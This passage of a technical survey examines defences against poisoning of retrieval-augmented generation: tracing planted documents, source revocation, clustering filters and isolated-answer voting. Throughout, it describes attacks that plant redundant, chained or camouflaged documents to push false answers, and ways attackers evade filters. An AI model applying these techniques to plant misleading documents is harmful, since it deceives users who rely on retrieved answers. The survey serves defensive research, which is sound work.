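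AttnTrace reduces this competition by random subsampling. It gives the model the question, a random selection of the texts and the false answer, then records the attention each selected text receives. It repeats this with other random selections and averages the results. When a selection includes only one or two of the copies, they receive more attention. Within each text, AttnTrace averages only the highest token weights, because attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops, and the rest add mostly noise.

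On HotpotQA, AttnTrace had a precision and recall of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM. It took about 10 seconds per answer, while TracLLM took more than 100.

Subsampling could work less well for chains, because it separates documents that depend on each other as often as documents that compete. If each subsample contains 40% of the texts, a given pair appears together in only about 16% of subsamples. Document b1 might attract attention without a1 because it contains the word "Denmark", but a1 might attract little without b1.

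AttnTrace also requires access to the model's internal weights. When the model is closed, AttnTrace's developers suggest running an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B on the same texts. The result describes the open model's attention, and that model may rely on different documents than the closed one does. In either case, the defender has to confirm the suspected documents by removing them and running the original model again.

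### Deleting one planted document can bring up the next

So far, the search has covered only the texts that the model read. An attacker may have planted more documents than the retriever returned. The tests that measure v do not replace a deleted document, but a live retriever replaces it with the next one in the ranking, which may also be planted.

Suppose that an attacker has planted eight redundant documents, p1 to p8, which rank above all the honest documents, h1, h2 and so on. The system retrieves five documents at a time:

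| Step | Retrieved set | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any deletion | p1, p2, p3, p4, p5 | False |
| After deleting p1 to p5 | p6, p7, p8, h1, h2 | False |
| After deleting p6 to p8 | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5 | Correct |

A perfect tracing method would find all five planted documents in the original retrieved set, but the user would still get the false answer after those documents were deleted.

Refilling the retrieved set can also keep a chain working after one of its documents is deleted. Suppose the retriever returns a1, b1 and three honest documents, with a2 and b2 ranked sixth and seventh. Removing a1 from the retrieved set stops the false answer, so the group looks like a simple chain. But when the defender deletes a1 from the corpus, a2 enters the retrieved set and, together with b1, restores the answer. Stopping the answer can therefore take more deletions from the corpus than removals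 from one retrieved set.

### RAGForensics

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed RAGForensics to find and remove the poisoned documents behind a false answer. It starts with a question and the false answer that a user reported, retrieves the top k documents, and has a language model judge each one separately. The prompt instructs the model to ignore whether the document or the answer is true and to decide only whether the document is meant to bring about that answer. RAGForensics removes the documents that the model flags, retrieves again, and stops when it has found k documents that the model considers harmless.

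In the example with eight planted documents, a perfect judge would flag five documents in the first round and three in the second. The third round would return h1 to h5, and the search would end after 15 judgements.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on three question sets against three attacks: two versions of PoisonedRAG and one based on planted instructions. Each test used 50 false answers, five planted documents per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the documents correctly, missing at most 3.2% of the planted ones and wrongly flagging at most 2.7% of the rest. Performance stayed about the same when the number of planted documents per question increased from 5 to 40, which is the main advantage of searching past the first retrieved set.

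RAGForensics was also tested against two ways of deceiving the judge. In one, each planted document included a statement that it would lead the model to the correct answer. In the other, each planted document contained the correct answer alongside the false claim. Accuracy stayed between 96.4% and 100%, and RAGForensics missed at most 4.7% of the planted documents.

Each of these planted documents promoted the target answer on its own, which is what the judge checks for. In InceptionRAG, the false answer follows only from two documents together, and that attack still succeeded on 48.0% of Natural Questions items against a system that used RAGForensics. This is probably because the judge evaluates one document at a time, so a link such as b1 seems unrelated to the question.

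Giving the judge all the retrieved documents at once might help it detect the connection between them, but it would also expose the judge to the attacker's whole argument. It is safer to use the judgements of single documents to find those that clearly promote the false answer, remove them, and check whether the system still gives that answer. If it does, the remaining documents need testing in groups.

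### RAGOrigin

Many of the same researchers built RAGOrigin, which combines several signals instead of relying on one judgement (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025, *Who Taught the Lie?*). It first ranks the whole corpus by similarity to the question and cuts the ranking into segments of k documents. The model then answers the question from each segment separately, moving down the ranking until half of the segments tested have not led to the false answer.

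With eight planted documents and k = 5, the first segment contains p1 to p5, and the second contains p6 to p8 and two honest documents. Both produce the false answer. The third and fourth contain only honest documents and do not produce it, so the search stops with 20 candidates. Each candidate then receives three scores:

- the similarity between its embedding and the question's
- how probable the question's wording becomes when a language model has just read the document
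- how probable the false answer becomes when the model sees only that document

RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale, averages them, and clusters the candidates into two groups. It labels the group with the higher average as poisoned. This avoids a fixed threshold, so the defender does not need to know how many documents the attacker planted.

Looking further down the ranking also helps the clustering. When Zhang and colleagues limited the search to the first five documents, RAGOrigin missed 48% of the texts planted by the standard version of PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, while the full search missed almost none. If all five documents are planted, splitting them into two groups always labels some of them harmless.

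The main tests covered nine attacks and five question sets, with five planted documents per question. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean candidate documents and missed less than 1% of the planted ones. Once the flagged documents were removed, no attack succeeded on more than 1% of questions. Tracing took about two seconds per answer when its parts ran in parallel on a machine with eight graphics processors. In a separate test with 5 to 50 planted documents per question, RAGOrigin missed at most 3% of the planted documents.

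ContextCite and AttriBoT did much worse on the same task. On the standard version of PoisonedRAG, they missed 33% and 37% of the planted documents and wrongly flagged 28% and 32% of the honest ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to both methods' use of a single measure of influence.

RAGOrigin also remained accurate against attackers who knew how it worked. Zhang and colleagues tried adding benign text to each planted document, adding text aimed at a different question, and adding strings of characters chosen to lower two of the three scores. On Natural Questions, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher, and RAGOrigin missed essentially none of the planted documents.

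Having several attackers made little difference to RAGOrigin's accuracy. It classified 99% of the candidates correctly when five attacks targeted the same question at once. When different attackers wanted different false answers to the same question, it found the documents behind the reported answer with at least 98% accuracy. But the other attackers' documents stay in the corpus, because RAGOrigin traces only the reported answer. After the deletion, those documents may move up the ranking and produce another false answer.

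Results for chains are encouraging but less conclusive. Zhang and colleagues planted pairs of texts that worked only together, and RAGOrigin missed at most 2% of them. However, each text began with the target question, which would raise the two scores that measure closeness to the question. The third score is a form of the single-document test, so it helps little with a chain. A link such as b1 might score low on all three. Still, an attacker has some reason to repeat the question's wording, because doing so helps get the document retrieved.

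RAGOrigin may also stop searching too early when a chain is duplicated. If a segment contains several spare a documents but no b document, the model does not answer "Denmark" from it, and the segment counts towards stopping even though more spares may lie further down. The complete chain in the first segment ensures that RAGOrigin notices the attack, but it may still miss some of the documents involved.

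### False reports and ordinary mistakes

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin both assume that the report that starts the investigation is correct. An attacker could report a correct answer as false, and the system might then find and delete the honest documents that support it. Redundant honest evidence would offer no protection, because these methods are designed to find every copy. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that a person check reports before any deletion. It also makes sense to move suspected documents to a separate store, where the retriever cannot reach them but the operator can restore them.

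A false answer may also come from the model's memory. RAGForensics tests for this by removing the documents it flagged and repeating the question. If the model still gives the same answer, RAGForensics rules out an attack. This may be wrong when the documents are coordinated, because the answer may persist if the trace missed part of the group.

RAGOrigin uses a better test, which measures v(∅) by putting the question to the model without any documents. In a trial with 100 mistakes per question set, all made without an attack, the test correctly identified 97% of them. If a false answer persists after the deletion but the model does not give it from memory, some document in the corpus is still producing it, and the defender should trace again.

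### Removing everything from one source

Tracing by content finds documents related to the reported question. The same attacker may have planted documents about a hundred other questions that no one has reported. A record of where each document came from lets the defender remove those too.

Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *RAGtrap*, propose recording where each document came from when it enters the corpus. The system stores the address the text came from, the party that supplied it, the time, the results of any checks, and a hash, which is a short code that changes if any character of the text changes. A digital signature shows whether anyone has altered the record since. The system keeps two indexes, one for finding a text's source from its hash and one for finding everything a source supplied.

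Once an investigator has a suspect passage, they can use its hash to find the source in a single lookup, without running a language model. The operator can then revoke the source, which deletes every passage it supplied and blocks new ones. In the Halden Bridge example, if a1 and a2 came from the same website, finding a1 would be enough to remove both, even if a2 had never been retrieved. Because deletion works by passage, the operator can also remove a paragraph that an attacker added to a shared page and keep the rest, provided the record distinguishes their sources.

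The exact match fails if the text has changed since it entered the corpus, such as when another program reformats it before the investigator sees it. Kapelinski and Kreutz recommend logging which passages the system retrieves for each answer, so that an investigator can read the original text from the store. The lookup also returns no source if two sources supplied identical text. The signature shows where a passage came from, not whether it is true, and an analyst or another program must identify the first suspect.

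An attacker can limit how many documents a revocation removes by spreading them across several sources. If a1 and a2 came from one website and b1 and b2 from another, revoking the first website would stop the answer "Denmark" but leave b1 and b2 in place. The attacker could then restore the chain by planting a replacement for a1 or a2 on a third site.

Revocation works best when a source is small or entirely under the attacker's control. If the record treats all of Wikipedia as one source, revoking it because of one bad edit would delete a huge amount of legitimate text. To avoid this, the operator would need to record individual editors or page versions, but an attacker can open new accounts.

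### Checking the corpus after removal

After deleting the suspected documents, the defender should run the complete system again on the original question so that the retriever can return other documents in their place. Rerunning only the model on what remains of the old retrieved set would not reveal p6 to p8. One correct answer is weak evidence, so the defender should run the question several times and read each answer. A different false answer may come from a second attacker, and a refusal may mean that the defender also deleted genuine evidence.

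The check should include paraphrases, such as "What is the birth country of the person who designed the Halden Bridge?" A new wording changes the similarity scores and may bring up planted documents that ranked too low for the original question. In one RAGOrigin experiment, Zhang and colleagues paraphrased the attacker's target questions and collected the attacks that succeeded, so planted documents can work for wordings the attacker did not anticipate.

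For a chain, the defender should also ask about each step separately. Deleting b1 and b2 stops the answer "Denmark", but a1 and a2 still name the wrong designer. A user who asks who designed the Halden Bridge could still be told Karl Voss, and one new document about Voss's birthplace would bring back the original false answer. If any of these questions produces a false answer, the defender should trace that answer too and repeat the checks after the next deletion.

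## Telling coordinated documents from honest agreement

A defender who filters documents before the user sees the model's answer usually does not know whether that answer is false, unlike someone tracing a reported error. If several retrieved documents agree, one attacker may have written them all, or honest writers may have checked the facts separately or copied each other. To distinguish these cases, the defender has only the documents and the model's response to them.

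### Filters that look for one unusual document

Some filters, such as the Attention-Variance Filter in *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025), rely on a planted document standing out from the rest. For each retrieved passage, this filter adds up the attention weights from the words of the answer, then converts the totals to percentages. If the variance of the percentages is above a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the largest share and measures again. It stops when the variance falls below the threshold or it has removed as many passages as the defender thinks an attacker could have planted.

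The filter works fairly well against a single planted passage. Choudhary and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions about recent news with one PoisonedRAG passage among ten. Depending on the model, the attack succeeded 25.0% to 30.0% of the time without the filter and 6.8% to 12.6% with it. With four planted passages among the ten, the attack succeeded 32.67% of the time on average, even with the filter.

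Much of the difference comes from how variance is calculated. Suppose one planted passage receives 30% of the attention and the other nine share the rest equally. The variance is about 44, well above the experiments' threshold of 26.2. Now suppose four planted passages receive 15% each and the other six share the rest equally. The planted passages together have 60% of the attention, but the variance is only about 17, so the filter removes nothing.

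An attacker can also disguise a single passage so that it attracts less attention. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests, this took up to five hours of computing per question and succeeded at most 35% of the time. An attacker who can already write to the corpus can add a few more passages far more easily.

The filter has the opposite problem when honest evidence is scarce. If only one or two passages contain the correct answer, they may attract most of the attention, and the filter may remove them. ZKIP makes the same mistake with document c in the Halden Bridge example.

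Another approach looks for anything unusual in the retrieved set as a whole. Levi (2026), in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, had a model summarise sets of five documents and compared the summaries with those of sets known to be clean. The test missed 486 of 2,496 sets in which one to three documents were planted. It needs clean documents on the same subject for comparison, and it does not identify which documents were planted. The study was too small to measure how often the test raises false alarms.

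### GuardRAG: looking for a tight group

Documents written to support the same false answer tend to resemble each other. Jiao and colleagues checked this in 900 retrieved sets, covering three attacks and three question sets. In 896 of them, the planted documents were closer to each other on average than to the honest ones. Their filter, GuardRAG, looks for that closeness and needs no extra runs of the language model:

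1. The retriever returns ten documents instead of five. When two have embeddings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, GuardRAG keeps only the higher-ranked one.
2. GuardRAG groups the remaining documents by the distances between their embeddings, using a threshold that it sets separately for each question.
3. It scores every group of at least three documents and removes the one with the highest score. If no group is that large, it keeps everything.

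To set the threshold, GuardRAG sorts the distances from each document to its nearest neighbour and takes the midpoint of the largest gap between consecutive values. One test question asked what Kasper Schmeichel's father was voted to be in 1992. The five planted documents had nearest-neighbour distances of 0.319 to 0.362, and the other five had distances of at least 0.611, so the threshold was 0.486.

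GuardRAG starts with each document in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until the average distance between the closest remaining pair exceeds the threshold. In the Schmeichel example, this put the five planted documents in one group and left the others ungrouped. If the midpoint is above the threshold's cap of 0.702, GuardRAG does no grouping and therefore removes no group. Jiao and colleagues set the cap at 80% of the average distance between clean documents retrieved for the same question.

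The score of a group is

r × log(n + 1) × 1/σ

where r is the cosine similarity between the question and the centre of the group, n is the number of documents, and σ is their average distance from the centre. A large, compact group close to the question gets a high score. Compactness can easily outweigh size. A group of five scores only 29% more than an equally relevant and compact group of three, whereas halving σ doubles the score.

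In 862 of the 900 sets, all the retrieved planted documents fell into a single group. With five PoisonedRAG documents per question, GuardRAG reduced the attack's success rate from 23–40% to 0–8% for GPT-4o and from 77–87% to 2–8% for Llama-2-13B.

Retrieving more documents mattered mainly for accuracy, because removing the planted documents is of limited use if little honest evidence is left. Jiao and colleagues tested the grouping and removal with three planted documents per HotpotQA question. With five retrieved documents, the attack succeeded 8% of the time and the system answered 60% of the questions correctly. With ten, the attack succeeded 3% of the time and the system answered 86% correctly.

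### Attackers who split the group

An attacker's obvious response to GuardRAG is to plant documents that do not form one group. Jiao and colleagues tried this by splitting five planted documents into sets of three and two, with different content in each set. GuardRAG still reduced the attack's success rate from 76% to 6%.

That result is only weak evidence that GuardRAG works against planted documents that form separate groups. GuardRAG removes only one group, so if the two sets had formed separate groups, it could have removed at most three of the five documents, or 60%. It removed 99%, so the two sets must usually have merged.

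A stronger attacker chose five documents from fifteen candidates, using feedback from GuardRAG to keep them dispersed. GuardRAG then removed only 72% of the planted documents, and the attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without the filter.

Chains could cause a different problem because their steps concern different facts. In the Halden Bridge example, a1, a2 and the honest document c all name a designer, while b1 and b2 describe Karl Voss. If the embeddings reflect those subjects, GuardRAG will find one group of three and one pair, which is too small to remove. Removing the group of three stops the answer "Denmark", but it also removes the only evidence for "Norway". GuardRAG could miss the two-document InceptionRAG attack, unless the attack's documents happened to be grouped with others.

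### When honest documents form the tight group

Honest documents about one fact can be as similar to each other as planted ones. Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on clean retrieved sets, where it answered 90% of the questions correctly. Adding near-identical copies of correct passages made no difference, because the first stage keeps only one of them. Adding paraphrases reduced accuracy to 72%. The paraphrases were different enough to pass the first stage but similar enough to form a group, and GuardRAG removed an average of 3.56 documents per question as suspicious.

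Planted and honest documents can also end up in the same group. For a question about which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania, GuardRAG grouped five planted documents with four honest ones and removed all nine. The only document left was an apartment listing. The model still gave the right county, presumably from memory, so this case would count as a success in an accuracy score.

Tests of TrustRAG, an earlier defence, show how large this hidden loss can be. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes TrustRAG as removing unusually tight clusters of documents, as well as documents that conflict with what the model learned in training. The paper tests TrustRAG with no attack present, using Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions from HotpotQA and NeoQA. NeoQA's questions are about fictional events, so a model cannot answer them from memory.

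| Question set | Correct with no documents | Correct with ordinary retrieval | Correct with TrustRAG | Documents TrustRAG removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 37.2% | 49.1% | 43.7% | 12.8% |
| NeoQA | 3.3% | 29.1% | 5.8% | 91.5% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed nearly all the documents and left the system little better than one with no retrieval. Jung and colleagues also tried a wide range of clustering thresholds, but accuracy never rose above 12.62%. NeoQA is a more relevant test than HotpotQA for a company that uses RAG to answer questions about its own files or recent events, because on HotpotQA the model's memory hides much of the damage.

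The attack in the same paper, also called CamoDocs, targets filters that rely on resemblance. Each planted document mixes the false claim with harmless text on the subject and does not repeat the user's question. The documents' embeddings are also more spread out than those of PoisonedRAG documents. Against TrustRAG on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, CamoDocs succeeded 29.1% of the time and PoisonedRAG 8.2%. The gap was only about three percentage points on Natural Questions and MS MARCO.

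The gap between PoisonedRAG and CamoDocs was larger with a much simpler filter, which removed every document that closely matched the wording of the question. On HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG succeeded 7.6% of the time and CamoDocs 75.2%.

This camouflage has drawbacks for the attacker. Averaged over seven defences on MS MARCO, CamoDocs succeeded 24.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for PoisonedRAG, probably because documents that do not repeat the question tend to rank lower. Some of the camouflaged text is also near-nonsense, which a human reviewer would notice. Jung and colleagues did not test GuardRAG, but it relies on the same kind of clustering, and its results against dispersed documents suggest that it would have some trouble with CamoDocs too.

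### Why the text cannot settle the matter

Better clustering would reduce these errors but could not eliminate them. Agreement between documents is evidence only to the extent that their sources are independent, and their text does not reliably show whether they are.

Suppose five documents support a claim, and each is three times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. If the five writers worked independently, the ratios multiply, and together the documents favour the claim by 3⁵, or 243 to 1. If four writers copied the fifth, the ratio is still 3 to 1, because the copies would repeat the original whether or not it was right. Someone who started with even odds should be 99.6% confident in the first case and 75% in the second. If an attacker wrote all five and would have published them regardless of the truth, they provide no evidence, though their wording could be the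 same as in the other two cases.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves this point. Suppose two reports, each with a 70% chance of being right, both answer yes to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability that the answer is yes remains 0.700. If the reports are independent, it is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.845. A rule that uses only the reports must give the same probability in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 0.072 in one of them. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) proves more generally that no fixed rule can always recover the shared sources from the text if the same text could have come from differently related sources.

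Similar text can still be a clue to a shared source, but perhaps a weak one. In one of Bara's experiments, a language model wrote reports from invented company memos, and a program clustered the reports to estimate how many separate sources they came from. Changing how alike the reports looked shifted the estimate by 1.425 clusters on average, while a fourfold change in the real number of sources shifted it by only 0.040.

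Most real sources are neither fully independent nor exact copies. Two reporters may read the same press release and make different mistakes in summarising it. For measurements with normally distributed errors, equal variance and a correlation of ρ between any two, k sources are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Five sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.67, and no number of such sources is worth more than 2.

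The formula is only approximate for other kinds of evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source, with a correlation of 0.3, are worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88. Counting all three as one report would therefore discard real evidence, though counting them separately would overstate it.

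### Clues to copying

Honest copying is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 6,877 outlets and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since they sampled only about 28% of the collection. Of the 150 matched pairs they labelled, 52 were the same news-agency story run by both outlets, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 22 involved one outlet licensing the text. Most of the rest were false matches caused by standard wording such as login notices.

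Copying is poor evidence of an attack. A filter that deleted every group of matching articles would delete ordinary agency reports. It makes more sense to keep one document from each group so the group counts only once, as GuardRAG's first stage does with near-identical documents. Its third stage removes a suspicious group entirely.

Reworded copies are also difficult to find. Metales and colleagues tested a program that compares short runs of words. It recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 200 articles rewritten by each of three language models. Their second test compares names, numbers, dates and quotations instead. A rewriter usually keeps these, while an independent reporter tends to add new ones, such as another witness or another number. If fewer than 40% of the items in the later article are new, the test classifies it as a copy.

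The second test caught 91% of one model's rewrites, and 74% when that model also added invented details. It wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports of the same event. But it detected 17% of articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because the journalists had usually added their own material. It may also be less reliable for RAG, where a passage can be too short to contain many names. Two honest 100-word passages about the Halden Bridge's designer might contain almost the same names.

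Shared mistakes are often better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Suppose two websites are each wrong about 20% of the facts they publish, and there are ten equally likely wrong answers for each fact. Working independently, they would both give the correct answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time. If one copied everything from the other, those figures would be 80% and 20%. Copying makes a shared correct answer only 1.25 times as likely, but a shared wrong answer 50 times as likely. As Shao and colleagues note, data integration researchers infer dependence between sources from the sources' data and weight their votes accordingly.

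This method needs sources with a history of claims that someone can check. A new website with one page about the Halden Bridge has no such history. The defender also cannot count the disputed answer as a shared mistake without already knowing it is wrong.

### False identities

Requiring agreement from several websites or authors may not avoid these problems, because an attacker can operate under several names. Bara credits John Douceur's 2002 work with introducing the Sybil attack, in which one participant creates many identities. In a corpus built from the web, those identities could be websites, and five domains may have one owner. Counting domains helps only if separate domains are hard for the attacker to obtain.

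Records of where documents came from can reveal some connections, such as a shared publisher or a link back to the same report. But as Bara points out, they cannot prove that sources are independent, because two sources may share a third that the records omit. People who want to look independent may also leave out or falsify connections.

Even with good records, independence has to be judged separately for each claim. Liu and colleagues note that two articles can share a source for one claim and have separate evidence for another. For example, two biographies of an engineer might take the list of his bridges from the same encyclopedia but his birthplace from different archives. Their agreement on the birthplace would count for more than their agreement on the bridges. A filter that groups documents by publisher would miss this distinction.

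### How language models weigh repetition

A defender could let the language model judge how many independent sources support a claim, if the model discounted copies by itself. Metales and colleagues tested four models on 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not know the answers from training. They showed each model one or more reports from invented news outlets and asked whether the claim was true. The table shows how often each model accepted the false claims.

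| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 0% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 62% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

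The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies from different outlets as confirmation and largely ignored the note about the shared source. For Llama 3.2, this effect came entirely from the outlet names, which gives an attacker with several websites an advantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted most claims after a single report, so removing copies could do little to protect it. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more claims when the wording varied, although different wording does not show that reports are independent.

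Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have treated the note as a warning. It rejected every false claim that came with the note, but accepted 64% of the same claims after one report without it. It also rejected all the true claims about invented people when they came with the note. A label meant to prevent double counting can therefore make a model reject honest reports.

More copies of a false claim do not always make a model more likely to accept it. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer false claims with ten copies than with three. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that exact repetitions have less effect on most models than the effect of a single message would predict. It found that models adopt an error more readily when it matches an answer they already treated as plausible, so an attacker who chooses a believable target answer may need fewer documents.

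Telling a model to count each source once has mixed effects. Shao and colleagues gave four models puzzles in which two sources had each issued three reports, and compared the models' stated probabilities with the exact ones. In some puzzles, the errors in one source's reports were independent, so each report added evidence. On those puzzles, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their mean squared error rose by 0.044. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 cases, yet its error fell by 0.014.

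For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction increased the error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and reduced it by the same amount when they were exact copies. Whether the instruction helps depends on the model and on how closely the documents are related, so a defender has to test it on the system they are defending.

Training can also reduce the effect of repetition. The method in *Whose Facts Win?* reduced it by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources. This method changes the model's weights, so an operator who rents a closed model can't use it.

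### Grouping documents before the model reads them

The operator can instead combine related documents before passing them to the model. How a system divides text can affect the model's answer even when the words stay the same. Liu and colleagues gave four small open models 160 words of evidence from one source, either as one record or as four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. A RAG system that cuts a long article into passages may therefore give that article extra weight by accident.

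If a defender mistakes honest agreement for copying and merges the documents, the true answer loses legitimate support. When Liu and colleagues merged passages from four separate sources into one record, the answer those passages supported lost 9 to 32 points.

Metales and colleagues tested the whole procedure on 15,084 real news articles after inserting true and false claims into them. Their two detectors grouped the articles that seemed to be copies, and the model saw only one report from each group. The table shows how often two models accepted the false claims.

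| Model | All reports | One per group: copies | One per group: rewrites | One per group: rewrites with invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 | 57–67% | 9% | 14% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 | 56–62% | 7% | 9% | 25% |

Acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 points for phi4 and by 10 points for Llama 3.2. For phi4 at least, that is a small loss for such a large reduction.

The procedure does not help when an attacker writes each document separately. Metales and colleagues called this collusion and simulated it with two sources that made the same false claim without copying each other. phi4 accepted 60% of these claims whether or not the system grouped the reports, since there were no copies to group. A rule requiring two apparently independent sources accepted every false claim from colluding sources and rejected half of the true claims because they had only one source. Varied PoisonedRAG-style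 documents on separate websites would pose much the same problem for such a system.

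## Answering so that a small group cannot decide

A defender can limit how much a few documents affect the answer without identifying which ones an attacker planted. Filtering requires identifying them, and the text is often not enough to do that. In isolated answering, the model answers the question from each retrieved document separately, and a program combines the answers. Each planted document can then change only the answer drawn from it, so the attacker needs enough planted documents to outvote the rest.

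### A vote among documents

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach as a defence against poisoned documents. Its system, RobustRAG, tells the model to reply "I don't know" when a document contains nothing relevant, and ignores those replies.

The simplest way to combine the other answers is a majority vote. Suppose the system retrieves ten documents, of which seven give the answer X, one gives Y and two give no answer. If an attacker replaces a document that gives X with one that gives Y, X loses a vote and Y gains one, so X's lead shrinks by two.

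| Documents replaced | Votes for X | Votes for Y | Lead of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Replacing two documents can't change the answer, but replacing three can produce a tie. In general, the answer is safe if the lead is more than twice the number of replaced documents.

An attacker who can only add documents to the corpus may need more of them, because new documents push out the lowest-ranked ones, not the ones the attacker would choose. If the Y document and the two abstaining ones rank lowest, three planted documents replace them and X still wins by 7 to 3. The attacker would need five planted documents for a tie. But if the three lowest-ranked documents all say X, three planted documents are enough for a tie. For p planted documents, Xiang and colleagues count the votes of the k − p honest documents that would remain.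 The answer is safe if it leads by more than p votes among them.

This guarantee holds whatever the planted documents contain and however they support each other, even if the attacker knows the question, the model and the defence. The form of support does affect how many votes they get. In the Halden Bridge example, none of the four documents in the duplicated chain answers the question by itself, so all four abstain and c wins with a single vote for "Norway". If the attacker had instead planted four redundant documents, "Denmark" would win by 4 to 1.

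Isolated answering therefore stops attacks that need several documents to be read together, but it fails when most of the retrieved documents each support the same false answer. Xiang and colleagues consider a robust answer possible only when useful honest documents outnumber planted ones, because otherwise even a person could not reliably find the truth from the documents alone.

### Combining written answers

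A simple vote works for multiple-choice questions, but with free-form answers it would count "Norway" and "The designer was Norwegian-born" separately, even though they mean the same thing. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It then has the model answer the question using the common keywords, without the documents. Repeating a word within one document doesn't help an attacker, because each document's answer can add only one to a keyword's count.

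Suppose a keyword must appear in at least three answers to be kept, and the attacker has planted two documents. A keyword found in three or more honest answers is always kept, and one found in none can reach a count of only two, so the attacker can affect only keywords found in one or two honest answers. To certify an answer, RobustRAG runs the model with every combination of those keywords and checks that each result is correct. If there are more than about 15 such keywords, it skips this check and counts the answer as uncertified.

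Keywords lose too much information when the answer is long, such as a biography. RobustRAG has a second method for these answers. The model reads each document separately, and the system adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. A document can add at most 1 to any token's total. When the two highest totals are close, the system can use the token that the model would choose without any documents. This method requires access to the model's probabilities.

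On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an undefended system. It could certify 38% as correct under any attack within the assumed limit, while the undefended system could certify none. The certified figure is a lower bound, and RobustRAG did better against actual attacks, cutting their success rates from over 90% to about 10%. But Xiang and colleagues focused on one planted document among ten, so these results provide little evidence of how well the defence works against coordinated groups.

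### Keeping the largest consistent set

RobustRAG's final answer comes from keywords or combined probabilities, which discards much of what the documents say. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use isolated answers only to choose which documents the model should read together:

1. The model answers the question from each document separately.
2. A smaller language model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other.
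3. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If there is a tie, it prefers the set with higher-ranked documents.
4. The model reads all the documents in that set and writes the final answer.

In one of their examples, two of five documents are planted, and the largest consistent sets, by rank, are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. The system chooses {1, 2, 3}. Finding the largest set can take exponential time, but checking all of the roughly one million subsets of 20 documents takes only milliseconds.

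Letting the model read whole documents helped most with long answers. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 80.1 out of 100 on biography writing, compared with 61.2 for RobustRAG and 81.0 for an undefended system.

Shen and colleagues prove two guarantees. If the contradiction test is perfect and fewer than half the documents are planted, the chosen set contains exactly the honest documents. If the test errs rarely enough and at most a fifth of the documents are planted, the chance of choosing any planted document shrinks exponentially as the number of retrieved documents grows. The second guarantee applies only when that number is large enough, so it doesn't give a definite failure rate for ten retrieved documents. The contradiction test they used was about 91% accurate on a standard benchmark and 70.2% on deliberately difficult examples.

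Both guarantees also assume that planted documents lead to answers that contradict those from honest documents. A chain can violate that assumption. If the model reads a1 or b1 alone, it replies "I don't know", which doesn't contradict any other answer. All five Halden Bridge documents would then form one consistent set, and the model would read them together and answer "Denmark".

In their experiments, Shen and colleagues removed every document that produced "I don't know" before looking for contradictions. They describe this step as a convenient way to handle irrelevant documents, but here it would decide the outcome by removing the whole chain and leaving only c. It would also remove the links of an honest chain.

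Zhang and colleagues tested a defence of this kind against InceptionRAG's two-document chains. It reduced the attack's success rate from 88.0% to 56.5% on Natural Questions, from 90.3% to 78.6% on HotpotQA and from 83.3% to 76.0% on MS MARCO. Only two of the ten retrieved documents were planted, which is within the one-fifth limit. The attack therefore probably still often succeeded because the planted documents often did not contradict the honest ones, not because there were too many of them.

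The use of rank is also questionable. Shen and colleagues designed ReliabilityRAG for web search, where a high rank is some evidence of quality because search engines have fought manipulation for decades. Rank is much weaker evidence in a system that scores passages only by their closeness to the question, because attackers can write passages to match it. For this reason, Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on rank.

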